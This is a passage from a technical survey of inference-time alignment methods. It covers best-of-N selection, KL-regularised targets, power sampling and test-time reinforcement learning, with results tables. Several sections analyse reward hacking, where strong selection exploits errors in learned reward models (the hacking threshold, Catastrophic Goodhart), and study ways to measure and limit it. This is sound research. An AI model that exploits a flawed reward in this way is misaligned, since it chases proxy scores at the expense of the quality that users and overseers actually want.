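| Task | OASST, 1.4B parameters | Gemma, 2B | Llama, 3B | ArmoRM, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +0.9, −5.6 | +5.6, +4.1 | +12.0, +12.1 | +12.4, +13.1 |
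| MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | −0.7, −5.6 | +14.3, +7.6 | +24.5, +25.4 | +21.1, +16.2 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | +3.4, +3.3 | +18.4, +15.4 | +41.5, +41.7 | +26.7, +21.7 |

The margins of error are about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 to 6 on the other tasks, so many of the differences could be due to chance. The comparison also favours the pessimistic rule, because it used its best β while best-of-N used a fixed, very large N. Huang and colleagues suspect the advantage is small because answers are either right or wrong. The ideal target is then the base model restricted to correct answers, for which maximum and average coverage are equal.

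Block also co-wrote a partial rebuttal, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). They argue that average true reward is often the wrong measure, since people supply comparisons, not numbers. They use the win rate, the probability that a response beats one from the base model, and measure the reward model's error by how often it misorders a pair. Under these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal, and the pessimistic rule can be arbitrarily worse than the alternative they propose. This makes sense because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, while the pessimistic rule depends on their size.

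Best-of-N still deteriorates when N is too large. Their alternative penalizes any probability that the output distribution gives a response beyond M times its probability under the base model. Its guarantee does not weaken as N grows.

Another approach keeps the KL penalty but transforms the reward. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) finds that using a learned reward unchanged is suboptimal under a KL penalty, and that the best replacement has a threshold structure. With GPT-4 as the judge, responses generated with the transformed reward won or tied against the baselines 66% of the time on average.

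### Choosing how hard to select

All these methods have a setting whose right value depends on how wrong the reward model is. That error cannot be measured from the reward model's scores alone, so choosing the setting requires some true scores, for instance from people, an answer key or a more expensive judge.

Khalaf and colleagues call the setting at which true quality peaks the *hacking threshold*. Their procedure, HedgeTune, takes a sample of responses with both learned and true scores, converts the learned scores to percentiles and solves for the setting at which the average true score stops rising. It works for best-of-N, soft best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson. The condition is simplest for the exponential target. As 1/β increases, average quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between score and quality among the sampler's outputs. Lowering β therefore improves average quality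 as long as higher-scoring outputs still tend to be better.

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the average true reward has at most one peak or one trough as N grows. The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, but it fails for some of them. Suppose the true reward is 1 for scores between the 50th and 60th percentiles and above the 99.9th, and 0 otherwise. The average is then 0.101 at N = 1, 0.112 at N = 2, 0.015 at N = 10 and 0.63 at N = 1,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. The theorem holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the score increases. Otherwise it is safer to compute the average for many values of N than to solve for a single turning point.

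In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and reversed the relationship between score and quality in the top 5%. With about 50 draws, soft best-of-N with a tuned β had about 10% higher true reward than best-of-N. They also trained small reward models on preferences generated by a larger one, whose scores served as the true reward. Some of the small models produced the rise and fall in true reward, and tuning found the peak. When a small model's scores conflicted with the large one's throughout, the best choice was to return an ordinary base-model response.

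HedgeTune needs a true score for every response in its sample. The method in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needs only one per prompt, such as user feedback a company has already logged. A predictor estimates the quality of the response that best-of-N would pick from a set of fresh samples. The method then corrects this estimate using the prediction error on each logged response, multiplied by the ratio of that response's probability under best-of-N to its probability under the base model. Without ties, this ratio is close to N · uᴺ⁻¹ for a response at percentile u. Fresh samples are enough to estimate the ratio, so the method works with models that return only text.

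The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the predictor is poor. In a simulation with a flawed predictor, the uncorrected estimate was off by 0.37 at N = 256 and the corrected one by 0.003. But the width of the 95% confidence interval grew from 0.05 at N = 8 to 0.46 at N = 256. At N = 256, a logged response at the 99th percentile has a weight of about 20, while the median weight is almost zero, so a few responses determine the result.

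Schweisthal and colleagues propose two ways to choose N. One picks the N with the highest estimated quality. The other compares lower confidence limits on the improvement over a single response, and uses N = 1 if none of them is positive. With enough logged data, the second rule chooses a harmful N no more often than a rate the user sets, such as 5%. On GSM8K, with Qwen3.5-4B and a weak reward model, always using N = 256 often reduced accuracy, and the second rule reduced it less often than the first. The guarantee covers the average over prompts, so the chosen N can still be too large for some of them.

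### Changing the exponent on the base model

In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang and colleagues add a second setting, an exponent α on the base model. In the notation used here, their target is proportional to

p(y)^α · exp(r(y)/β)

An α above 1 favours responses that were already likely under the base model, and with α = 0 the base model's probabilities have no effect. One can approximate this target by resampling draws from the base model with weights p(y)^(α−1) · exp(r(y)/β).

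In the three-response example, setting α = 2 raises the best average quality from 0.65 to 0.77, reached at β ≈ 0.08. Squaring the base probabilities makes the response with the invented source 400 times less likely than the good one, instead of 20 times. This helps because the faulty response is rare, and it would lower quality if the base model often invented sources.

Wang and colleagues also allowed the reward's coefficient to be negative, and chose both settings using 200 questions with known answers. They tested this on multiple-choice science questions with images, using artificial reward models of varying accuracy. Without a reward model, the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 63.4% of questions correctly, or 66.1% when it always gave its most likely answer. When a reward model was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of guessing, a negative coefficient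 made its errors informative.

The weight can combine several scorers, each with its own coefficient, but combining them helps less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose each scorer picks the right one of two answers 69% of the time, with Gaussian errors. Ten scorers together are right 94% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 75% of the time if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. With that correlation, adding more scorers cannot raise accuracy above 76%.

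On GSM8K, Wang and colleagues scored each response by combining the log-probabilities that four small language models gave it. When Gemma-3-1B generated the responses, choosing the one with the highest score raised accuracy from 43.7% to 62.8%, compared with 59.4% for the best version of best-of-N. The fitted coefficient was 33.9 for Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four, and nearly zero for Gemma, which suggests that much of the gain probably came from using a stronger model to score a weaker model's responses. When Phi-3.5-mini generated the responses, the method reached 84.3% and best-of-N 84.5%.

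### Adding a safety constraint

A user may want helpful responses subject to a limit on harm. Chittepu and colleagues use one learned model for the reward r(y) and another for the cost c(y), and maximise the usual objective on condition that the average cost is at most τ. A standard technique, the Lagrange multiplier, turns the condition into a price λ per unit of harm. The target becomes

p(y) · exp((r(y) − λ · c(y))/β) / Z

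The average cost under this target never increases as λ rises, so one can find the right λ by binary search, using several base-model responses to each of a small set of prompts. If the target at λ = 0 already meets the limit τ, no penalty is needed. Otherwise the best λ makes the average cost equal to τ, since a larger λ gives up helpfulness for safety that the user did not ask for.

The condition applies only to the average cost. If the cost model assigns −1 to harmless responses and 1 to harmful ones, and the limit is 0, half of the responses may be harmful. The cost model can also be wrong, and strong selection then favours harmful responses that it scores as harmless. The calibration also assumes that the sampler follows the exponential target, which best-of-N does only approximately.

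Chittepu and colleagues tested the method with best-of-N on Llama-3.2-3B. According to separate reward and cost models, the calibrated cost weight of 0.6 gave more helpful responses than SafeDPO, a fine-tuning method, with competitive harmlessness. Safe RLHF, another fine-tuning method, did best overall. But the cost weight made little difference when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness scores had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models, so they argue that it was mostly measuring general quality. That is plausible, but the gain may also be partly specific to the learned models that measured it.

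### Learning the reward from labelled responses

Most of this theory takes the reward model's error as given. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) ask when data can make that error small enough. In their setting, a response is either good or bad, and the true reward belongs to a known class of functions. Each training example is a prompt with k base-model responses, each labelled good or bad. The learner must then pick a good response from k candidates for a new prompt.

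If the base model writes a good response at least one time in ten, 47 candidates include one with a probability of at least 99%. Finite data is enough to pick it out exactly when the class of reward functions has a finite *alignment dimension*. This is the largest number of response pairs such that, for every choice of one winner per pair, some reward function in the class labels all the winners good and all the losers bad. If there is no largest number, labels on some pairs may give no information about others.

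When the dimension is finite, the learner trains a model to compare two responses and uses it to run a tournament among the candidates. The amount of training data needed may depend on the number of candidates, k, so a model that is good enough for ten candidates may not be for a thousand. The theory does not yet cover graded rewards or a true reward outside the assumed class.

### Is staying near the base model enough?

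The case for relying on a KL penalty is strongest when the reward model's errors are independent of true quality under the base model. Suppose the score is true quality plus such an error. The weight then splits into exp(quality/β) · exp(error/β), and the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of quality. The target has the same average quality as it would with a perfect reward model, and lowering β never reduces it. The scores are still inflated, and for Gaussian errors Jain and colleagues give the inflation as the error variance divided by β. The only harm is that the target takes more compute to sample.

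This argument holds only if extreme errors are rare enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that relaxing the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit when errors are light-tailed, but that with heavy-tailed errors some distributions get arbitrarily high scores while being no better than the base model. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t². Moving 1% of the probability to responses with errors above 10,000 raises the average score by about 100 or more and adds only 0.13 nats of KL divergence. Moving 0.1% to errors above ten million raises it by about 10,000 and adds 0.02 nats. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared to be light-tailed, but they warn that future ones may not be. A fixed upper limit on scores rules out the unlimited version of the problem.

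Light tails are not enough if errors depend on quality, as in the three-response example. Under the exponential target, only the score separates a good response from a bad one with the same base probability. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generation, uses this point to explain why reward hacking persists under a KL penalty. A small KL divergence also does not prevent rare faults from becoming common. Raising a fault from one response in a thousand to one in ten can require a KL divergence of as little as 0.37 nats.

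Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that staying close to the base model is too conservative, because it penalises unusual responses whether or not their scores are likely to be wrong. They instead lower the scores of individual responses that are unfamiliar to the reward model. To measure unfamiliarity, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. At inference time, they subtract a multiple of the network's prediction error from each response's score before best-of-N selects the highest.

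Yu and colleagues trained the small network only on GSM8K and tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each cell shows accuracy at the best N and then at N = 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model minus unfamiliarity | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

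The correction greatly reduces the decline on GSM8K and raises the peak, so it uses more of the reward model's useful information. On the other two tasks, ignoring the reward model's score works better, because the reward model is unreliable there and the penalty for unfamiliarity only partly compensates.

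## Reweighting by the model's own likelihood

A sampler can also do without a reward model and favour the responses to which the base model already gives a high probability. Set the reward to

r(y) = β(α − 1) · log p(y), with α > 1

The weight exp(r(y)/β) is then p(y)^(α−1), and the target distribution is

p(y) · p(y)^(α−1) / Z = p(y)^α / Z

This is the *power distribution*. The regularisation strength β cancels, so the exponent α alone sets how far the target moves from the base model. At α = 1 the target is the base model, and as α grows it concentrates on the most likely response. Wang and colleagues put the same exponent on the base model but combined it with an external reward.

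The weight needs no training data or checker, but it doesn't measure whether a response is correct, so sharpening the distribution helps only where likely responses tend to be correct. In the four-response example, α = 2 raises the share of the invalid response Ay from 81% to 98% and lowers the share of valid responses from 18% to 2.4%.

### Why low temperature is different

The usual way to make a model's output less random is to lower the *temperature* τ. Before choosing each token, the sampler raises the next-token probabilities to the power 1/τ and renormalises them. Setting τ = 1/α gives the same exponent as the power distribution, but temperature sampling applies it to each token separately, without accounting for how likely the possible continuations are.

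Suppose a model opens with A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time. After A it always writes x, and after B it writes x, y or z with equal probability. With α = 4, the two methods give:

| Response | Base model | Temperature 1/4 | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ax | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Bx, By, Bz (each) | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

At low temperature, the first token is weighted 0.4⁴ for A and 0.6⁴ for B, so B is more likely. Under the power distribution, A has weight 0.4⁴ and B has three times 0.2⁴, so A is more likely. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces the probability of the base model's most likely response.

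*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the general relation. Let S be the sum of the next-token probabilities after raising each to the power α. Low-temperature sampling gives a response y the probability p(y)^α divided by the product of S over all its steps, whereas the power distribution divides p(y)^α by the same Z for every response. S is close to 1 when the model is nearly certain of the next token and small when many tokens are plausible. It is 1 after A and 1/27 after B, so low temperature favours the B responses by a factor of 27 compared with the power distribution. Masking distorts its target in the same way, because it divides by the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step.

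### Karan and Du's experiment

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) argue that this difference matters for reasoning because a few early tokens can leave a solution with no good continuation. To sample from the power distribution, they generate the response in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, they run ten Metropolis–Hastings steps with random cuts, as Faria and colleagues did for translation, but regenerate only up to the end of the block.

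They draw the new endings at temperature 1/α, which simplifies the acceptance rule. The powers of p cancel, leaving

min(1, product of S along the new ending / product of S along the old one)

The chain therefore favours endings in which the model assigns a higher probability to each next token. In the example with A and B, when a chain that redraws both tokens is at Ax, it proposes leaving 84% of the time but accepts only one in 27 of those proposals.

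They set α to 4 and tested three small models on competition mathematics (MATH500), Python programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The comparison was with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They trained it on mathematics only. Each cell shows accuracy on MATH500, HumanEval and GPQA, in per cent:

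| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6, 32.9, 27.8 | 49.8, 32.9, 27.8 | 40.0, 21.3, 27.3 |
| Low temperature | 69.0, 51.2, 35.3 | 62.8, 52.4, 30.3 | 47.8, 58.5, 29.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8, 57.3, 38.9 | 70.6, 62.2, 31.8 | 50.8, 73.2, 36.4 |
| GRPO | 78.5, 53.7, 39.9 | 74.0, 56.1, 35.4 | 40.6, 13.4, 35.9 |

On MATH500, power sampling comes within four points of GRPO for both Qwen models, without training. But sampling at low temperature gives much of the same gain over the base model with almost no extra compute. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it gives 19.4 of the 25.2 points. Power sampling's largest lead over GRPO, 59.8 points on HumanEval with Phi, is weak evidence for the method because GRPO made that model worse at programming.

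Karan and Du also measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k responses is correct. On MATH500, GRPO's pass@k flattened as k grew, while power sampling's stayed higher and ended level with the base model's. They estimated that power sampling generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary generation, using an approximation that drops smaller terms. A fuller formula in *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) gives about 12 times for the same settings.

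### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen?

The experiment is relevant to a dispute about what training does. Many researchers argue that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers mostly concentrates probability on solutions that the base model could already write. Trained models do better with one attempt, but several studies found that base models overtake them when both get many attempts. Trained models also tend to write solutions that were already likely under the base model. In Karan and Du's data, GRPO's solutions cluster at the top of the base model's range of likelihoods. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives a reason to expect this, namely that training can reward a correct solution only after the model has written one. If training only sharpened the base model's distribution, sharpening at inference time should match it, and in these tests it comes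 close.

However, similar scores don't show that two methods change a model in the same way. Correctness and likelihood weight the same base model differently, and in the four-response example they move the share of valid responses in opposite directions.

In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) compared the two weights by running the same reinforcement learning procedure with different rewards. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct initially solved 58.3% of MATH500. Rewarding correct answers raised this to 66.9% by the end of training. Rewarding log p(y) raised it to a peak of 63.5% before it fell to 19.6%. In the larger model whose training they tracked in detail, accuracy fell while the likelihood reward kept rising, so the problem was the objective rather than a failure to optimise it.

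The objective favours short responses, because each additional uncertain choice lowers the probability of the whole text. The power distribution has the same bias. Suppose a model writes a short proof half the time and a long one otherwise, making ten even two-way choices in a short proof and twenty in a long one. There are then 1,024 short proofs and about a million long ones. At α = 4, the power distribution produces short proofs about a billion (2³⁰) times as often as long ones, even though the base model produces both equally often. Mittal and colleagues checked this explanation by training with responses of a fixed length, and the model trained on likelihood then finished at 60.0%.

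On MATH500, searching for likely responses at inference time still did well. Power sampling reached 65.8% with the same model, and beam search reached 69.2%, more than training on correct answers. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct on three harder competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025), both methods scored below ordinary sampling. Training on correct answers improved both accuracy and pass@k there.

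These results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning is not the same as likelihood sharpening. They are weaker evidence that it creates new abilities, since a reward for correctness can also work by reweighting solutions that the base model sometimes writes. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues for the stronger claim that training improves the model's performance on subtasks it can already solve and combines them into reasoning paths absent from the base model. As a simple illustration, a model that gets each of ten steps right half the time completes all ten once in 1,024 attempts on average. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it completes all ten 35% of the time. Whether this is a new ability or sharpening depends partly on whether a probability of one in 1,024 counts as zero.

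### Faster samplers

Karan and Du's chain is slow because its steps must run one after another. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) avoids the chain by estimating the factor that low temperature leaves out. The exact next-token probability under the power distribution is proportional to

p(v | s)^α · (average of p(rest)^(α−1) over the base model's continuations of sv)

where p(rest) is the probability of the continuation given sv. In the A and B example, the average is 1 after A and 1/27 after B. For each of the most likely next tokens, the method writes several continuations and averages their powered probabilities. Because it then divides one estimate by another, the result has a bias proportional to 1/M with M continuations. A correction that combines estimates leaving out one continuation at a time reduces this to 1/M². Ji and colleagues report over ten times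 less delay than with the chain.

Azizi and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo instead. They prove that the best proposal that doesn't look ahead is sampling at temperature 1/α, which gives each particle a weight of S at every step. The particles' weights still diverge when the model is more uncertain about the next token after some prefixes than after others, so the method raises the exponent gradually from 1 to α. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, it solved 71.5% of problems and took 1.6 times as long as ordinary generation, while the chain solved 70.6% and took 28 times as long.

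Two other methods keep the chain but change where it cuts. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a paper also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, cut where the model's uncertainty about the next token jumps, since different approaches to a problem often diverge there. When they regenerated from positions with large jumps, 63% of the final answers were distinct, compared with 47% for small jumps. They prove that, in a simplified model of reasoning, the number of steps the chain needs grows with the number of decisions in a solution, while with random cuts it can grow with the number of tokens. Accuracy on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B rose from 67.4% to 71.9%.

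*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a sampler that also skips blocks where the model is nearly certain throughout, making it up to 12.6 times faster than the original chain. The sampler omits the correction that Zhou and colleagues include for choosing cuts unevenly, so even in the long run it only approximates the power distribution.

### Do the samplers reach their target?

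*A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) argues that none of the three main approaches gets close to the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. It attributes the gains to a cruder search for likely text.

Their evidence is strongest for Power-SMC. With 64 particles and α = 4, the effective sample size fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens of each resampling. If the log weights are roughly normal, a standard deviation of only 1.4 nats is enough to cause this. The final particles shared only six distinct prefixes, though repeated resampling also reduces the number of distinct prefixes when the weights are equal. More tellingly, the likelihoods of the sampled responses barely changed between α = 1.5 and α = 4, whereas samples from the target should become more likely as α rises.

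In Ji and colleagues' method, a single continuation dominates each average, which is a problem that arises because the log-probabilities of long continuations differ by hundreds of nats. Talwar and colleagues also describe the Markov chain as a hill climber that accepts almost any likelier text and little else. This description fits a chain that draws its endings from the unmodified base model, where the acceptance ratio is the likelihood ratio to the power α − 1. It fits Karan and Du's version less well, because that version draws endings at temperature 1/α, which makes the likelihoods cancel in the acceptance ratio.

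To test whether selection alone explains the gains, they built a simpler method. It writes 16 responses at low temperature, and every 64 tokens it keeps the four likeliest and copies them to restore the number. They also fine-tuned a model on the reward β(α − 1) · log p(y), a method they call Power-RLOO. Training starts from the model at temperature 1/α, so it only has to learn the factor for what follows. Each cell shows accuracy on MATH500 and GPQA, in per cent:

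| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 63.1, 31.4 | 75.4, 35.1 | 41.7, 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6, 31.9 | 76.9, 35.8 | 46.6, 28.0 |
| Best-of-N by average log-probability | 67.2, 32.2 | 77.0, 36.5 | 43.8, 28.7 |
| Best-of-N with periodic selection | 70.0, 29.7 | 76.9, 32.6 | 45.6, 26.5 |
| Power-RLOO | no result | 78.4, 41.0 | 43.6, 29.2 |

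On MATH500, periodic selection recovers most or all of Power-SMC's advantage over low-temperature sampling, including 6.9 of 7.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B. On GPQA, periodic selection scores below low-temperature sampling for every model. Ordinary best-of-N beats Power-SMC on GPQA by less than a point, and each question counts for half a point.

Power-RLOO was the best method for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by a clear margin on GPQA, but it did worse than Power-SMC on MATH500 for Phi. For the base Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed into overly short answers, as it did for Mittal and colleagues. Because Z is unknown, the training loss can show that the model is getting closer to the target, but not how far away it still is. With milder sharpening (α = 1.5), pass@k for large k was higher than without sharpening.

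Talwar and colleagues suggest that the inference-time samplers avoid the collapse because they don't sample accurately from the target distribution. Karan and Du's experiment is consistent with this. The power distribution favours solutions with fewer uncertain choices, which should tend to make responses shorter, but their sampler averaged 679 tokens on MATH500, against 600 for the base model.

The chain may also have had a programming flaw. Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* that the earlier implementation regenerates text only up to its current length, so a response can become shorter but never longer. In their two-token example, this keeps the total variation distance from the target at 0.5 however long the chain runs, while the distance for a corrected version converges to zero. A result from Mittal and colleagues points to a similar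 problem. Their power sampler solved 47.7% of MATH500 at α = 1, where the power distribution is the same as the base model's, but ordinary sampling solved 58.3%. Theodoropoulos and colleagues fix the flaw by always allowing regeneration up to a set maximum length. They also run several chains with different exponents and let them swap responses, so a sharply focused chain can receive a solution found by a more exploratory one.

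Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that selection among complete responses is only part of the explanation. They let best-of-N generate at least as many tokens as their own sampler and ranked its responses by average log-probability. Their sampler scored higher in five of six settings when best-of-N used a low temperature, and in all six when it used an ordinary temperature. This shows that revising a solution can be a better use of tokens than starting again, but it doesn't show that the sampler reaches the power distribution.

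Fine-tuning can also work better than it did for Power-RLOO. In *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), drawing sixteen candidates added 12.4 points to a model's accuracy without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the model to imitate the power distribution added 11.6 points with a single response, and running the sampler on the fine-tuned model added only 1.6 more. Power-RLOO's modest results may reflect its models and training method as well as the target distribution.

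### Sharpening before a vote

*Self-consistency*, a common way to use several responses, takes the most frequent final answer. Sharpening can make this vote less accurate even when it makes a single response more likely to be correct. Suppose a model has three correct solutions with probability 10% each and one wrong solution with probability 15%, with the remaining 55% spread evenly over 55 other wrong answers. The correct answer wins an ordinary vote by 30% to 15%. At α = 4, the correct answer's share rises to 37%, but the wrong solution's share rises to 63%. The power distribution weights each solution separately, so an answer gains little from being reachable in several ways.

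Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, measured this effect with three models on programming, olympiad mathematics and physics. They drew eight responses per problem from the base model and compared an equal vote with one that weighted each response by p(y)³, as α = 4 requires. The weighted vote did worse in seven of nine settings. The largest drop was from 34.1% to 15.7%, for a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on olympiad mathematics.

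That score is also below the 21.5% the model got from a single response, which suggests that the test measures more than lost diversity. Cubing the probabilities of long texts can give nearly all the weight to one of the eight responses, often one that involved few choices. The vote is then close to best-of-8 by total likelihood. Fresh samples from the power distribution might behave differently. When Yang and colleagues checked whether weighting could replace repeated sampling, the two methods agreed on 99.55% of 1,118 questions. But they weighted particles from Power-SMC, which are already sharpened, rather than responses from the base model.

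They also point out that the same exponent has very different effects on different problems. For α slightly above 1, the KL divergence of the power distribution from the base model is about (α − 1)²/2 times the variance of log p(y), which differs between problems. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise finds that using the best exponent for each problem beats any fixed exponent on MATH500, although some of that gap would appear by chance because the best of five settings is chosen using the correct answers.

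Yang and colleagues' remedy, SoftSat, replaces the log-probability with the response's rank u among the responses to the same problem, scaled so that the likeliest has u = 1. In their main experiments the weight is

exp(1 − (1 − min(u/0.75, 1))²)

before a final rescaling and clipping. Ranks have the same spread on every problem, and the weight stops growing at u = 0.75, so no single response can dominate. With eight responses, the likeliest gets only about 1.5 times the weight of the least likely. Compared with an equal vote, SoftSat did better in five settings, tied in one and did worse in three, with changes between −1.0 and +1.5 points. It avoids the large losses mainly by staying close to an equal vote.

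## Test-time reinforcement learning

A sampler that relies on the base model's own likelihood gains no new information about the problem. Observing a response's reward provides new information, but only about that response. Some researchers use these observations to try to sample from the KL-regularised optimum while learning the reward, keeping the model's parameters frozen. Others use them to update the parameters on the test problem itself.

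Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, make a similar distinction between "test-time scaling", which uses more computation, usually without lasting changes, and "test-time learning", which changes the model's state. They count prompts and external memory as part of the state, along with parameters, so a system that stores its best attempts and shows them to a frozen model also counts as learning.

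### An unknown reward and a frozen model

When the reward is unknown, the learner must work out what earns a high score and also find a response that earns one. Suppose a program's score is a weighted sum of ten measurable features, with unknown coefficients and no noise. After ten well-chosen trials, the learner can calculate all the coefficients and predict any program's score without running it. But it may still need millions of draws from the model to get a program with a high predicted score.

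Foster and colleagues analyse this situation for rewards that are linear in d features, where the learner sees a response's features only after drawing it. With known methods, the number of reward queries grows only with d and the desired accuracy, however rarely the base model writes good responses. But Foster and colleagues prove that, for rewards with a range of 1 and enough features, a learner must either test at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw a number of responses from the model proportional to the smaller of exp(1/(2β)) and the whole-response coverage C.

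The proof uses one hidden good response that the base model rarely generates. The bound holds even if the learner can also sample from the base model reweighted by any linear reward it chooses. Reweighting makes the hidden response likely only if the reward's coefficients are already almost right, and guessing them takes a number of attempts exponential in d. The construction uses a single prompt, so the bound applies to solving one problem as well as to learning over many.

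The SpannerSampling algorithm has two phases. In the first, it draws pairs of responses from the base model and compares their features. It queries the rewards of both responses only if the difference between their features points in a direction that earlier queries have not covered. The number of such directions is limited, so the algorithm can draw any number of pairs without many more reward queries.

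In the second phase, SpannerSampling fits the coefficients by least squares, samples from the base model reweighted by the fitted reward, queries the rewards of those samples and fits again. It samples by rejection, using an estimated Z. A badly fitted reward could favour responses far rarer than those the true target favours, and rejection sampling would then accept almost nothing. SpannerSampling therefore sets the fitted reward to zero wherever the first phase left it uncertain, which keeps the number of draws per sample close to C.

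The total number of draws grows in proportion to C, like the lower bound, but the other factors are large. With ten features, a reward range of 1, and β and the permitted shortfall both at 0.1, the worst-case bounds are about 10,000 reward queries and 10 billion × C draws, ignoring constants and logarithms. After learning, each new response still takes about C draws. Foster and colleagues also show that per-token coverage can replace C if the optimum has a suitable token-by-token form, for much the same reason that prefix values reduced the computation needed for guided generation.

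### Reinforcement learning for closed models

Hwang and colleagues' Agentic Monte Carlo also leaves the closed base model unchanged, but learns its values in advance on training tasks. It then runs sequential Monte Carlo with 15 of the model's trajectories, resampling them only at a few chosen steps.

Two shortcuts take it away from the posterior it aims at. The value network predicts the average future reward, whereas the correct value averages the exponential of the reward. And at the end the method returns the trajectory with the highest reward instead of drawing one at random. The table compares average scores with those of best-of-15, which also picks its winner by the environment's reward:

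| Environment | Closed model | One trajectory | Best-of-15 | Agentic Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| WebShop | GPT-5.1 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| SciWorld (simulated experiments) | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| SciWorld | GPT-5.1 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| TextCraft | GPT-5.1 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

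Most of the improvement comes from making 15 attempts. The learned values usually add a little more, but they make GPT-5.1 worse at TextCraft. Hwang and colleagues suggest that its trajectories there are short and confident, so the value network had little variety to learn from and resampling dropped some good trajectories. Asking an untrained language model to estimate the values did not consistently improve on best-of-15.

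Hwang and colleagues also compared the method with published results for GRPO, which updates the model's parameters. With the same 3-billion-parameter model, Agentic Monte Carlo scored higher than GRPO on SciWorld once it had 25 trajectories. With GPT-5.1 as the agent, it needed only five to beat a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. They ran their experiments on two desktop graphics cards, while GRPO needed eight data-centre cards. These scores depend on running many trajectories and keeping the best, which works in a simulated shop but not where each failed attempt has real consequences.

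### Training steps as a reweighting

Parameter updates can lead to the same target as sampling. Suppose each training step exactly maximises the average reward minus (1/η) times the KL divergence from the *current* model. By the derivation in the first section, the step multiplies the probability of every response by exp(η · r(y)) and renormalises. After k steps, the model is

p(y) · exp(kη · r(y)) / Z

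This is the exponential target with β = 1/(kη). In the four-response example with η = 0.5, two steps raise the share of valid responses from 18% to 37%, the same as with β = 1, and eight steps raise it to 92%, the same as with β = 0.25. Stopping earlier therefore has the same effect as raising β. If every step also includes a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original base model, the exponent levels off at 1/β and the user no longer has to choose when to stop.

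Real training follows this rule only roughly. Take the simplest trainable model, which has one adjustable score per response and gives each response a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Ordinary gradient ascent on the average reward changes each score in proportion to

p(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

so common responses change faster than rare ones. In the example, the score of Ay at first falls 81 times as fast as that of By, although both are invalid. An exact step would lower their probabilities by the same factor.

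The size of a step also varies. GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of responses and divides by the standard deviation. With 0/1 rewards, the gap between a success and a failure becomes 1/√(m(1 − m)), where m is the share of successes. This gap is 2.6 at m = 18%, 2 at 50% and 10 at 99%, so the user cannot work out which β the model has reached from the number of steps alone.

All of a language model's responses depend on the same parameters, so raising the probability of one changes the probabilities of many others, including some the model has never generated. This makes training depart from the exact reweighting, but it is also the main reason to train. After a hundred near misses, a frozen model still samples from the same distribution when given the same prompt, while an updated model may have learned what the near misses had in common.

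### Rewarding agreement with the majority

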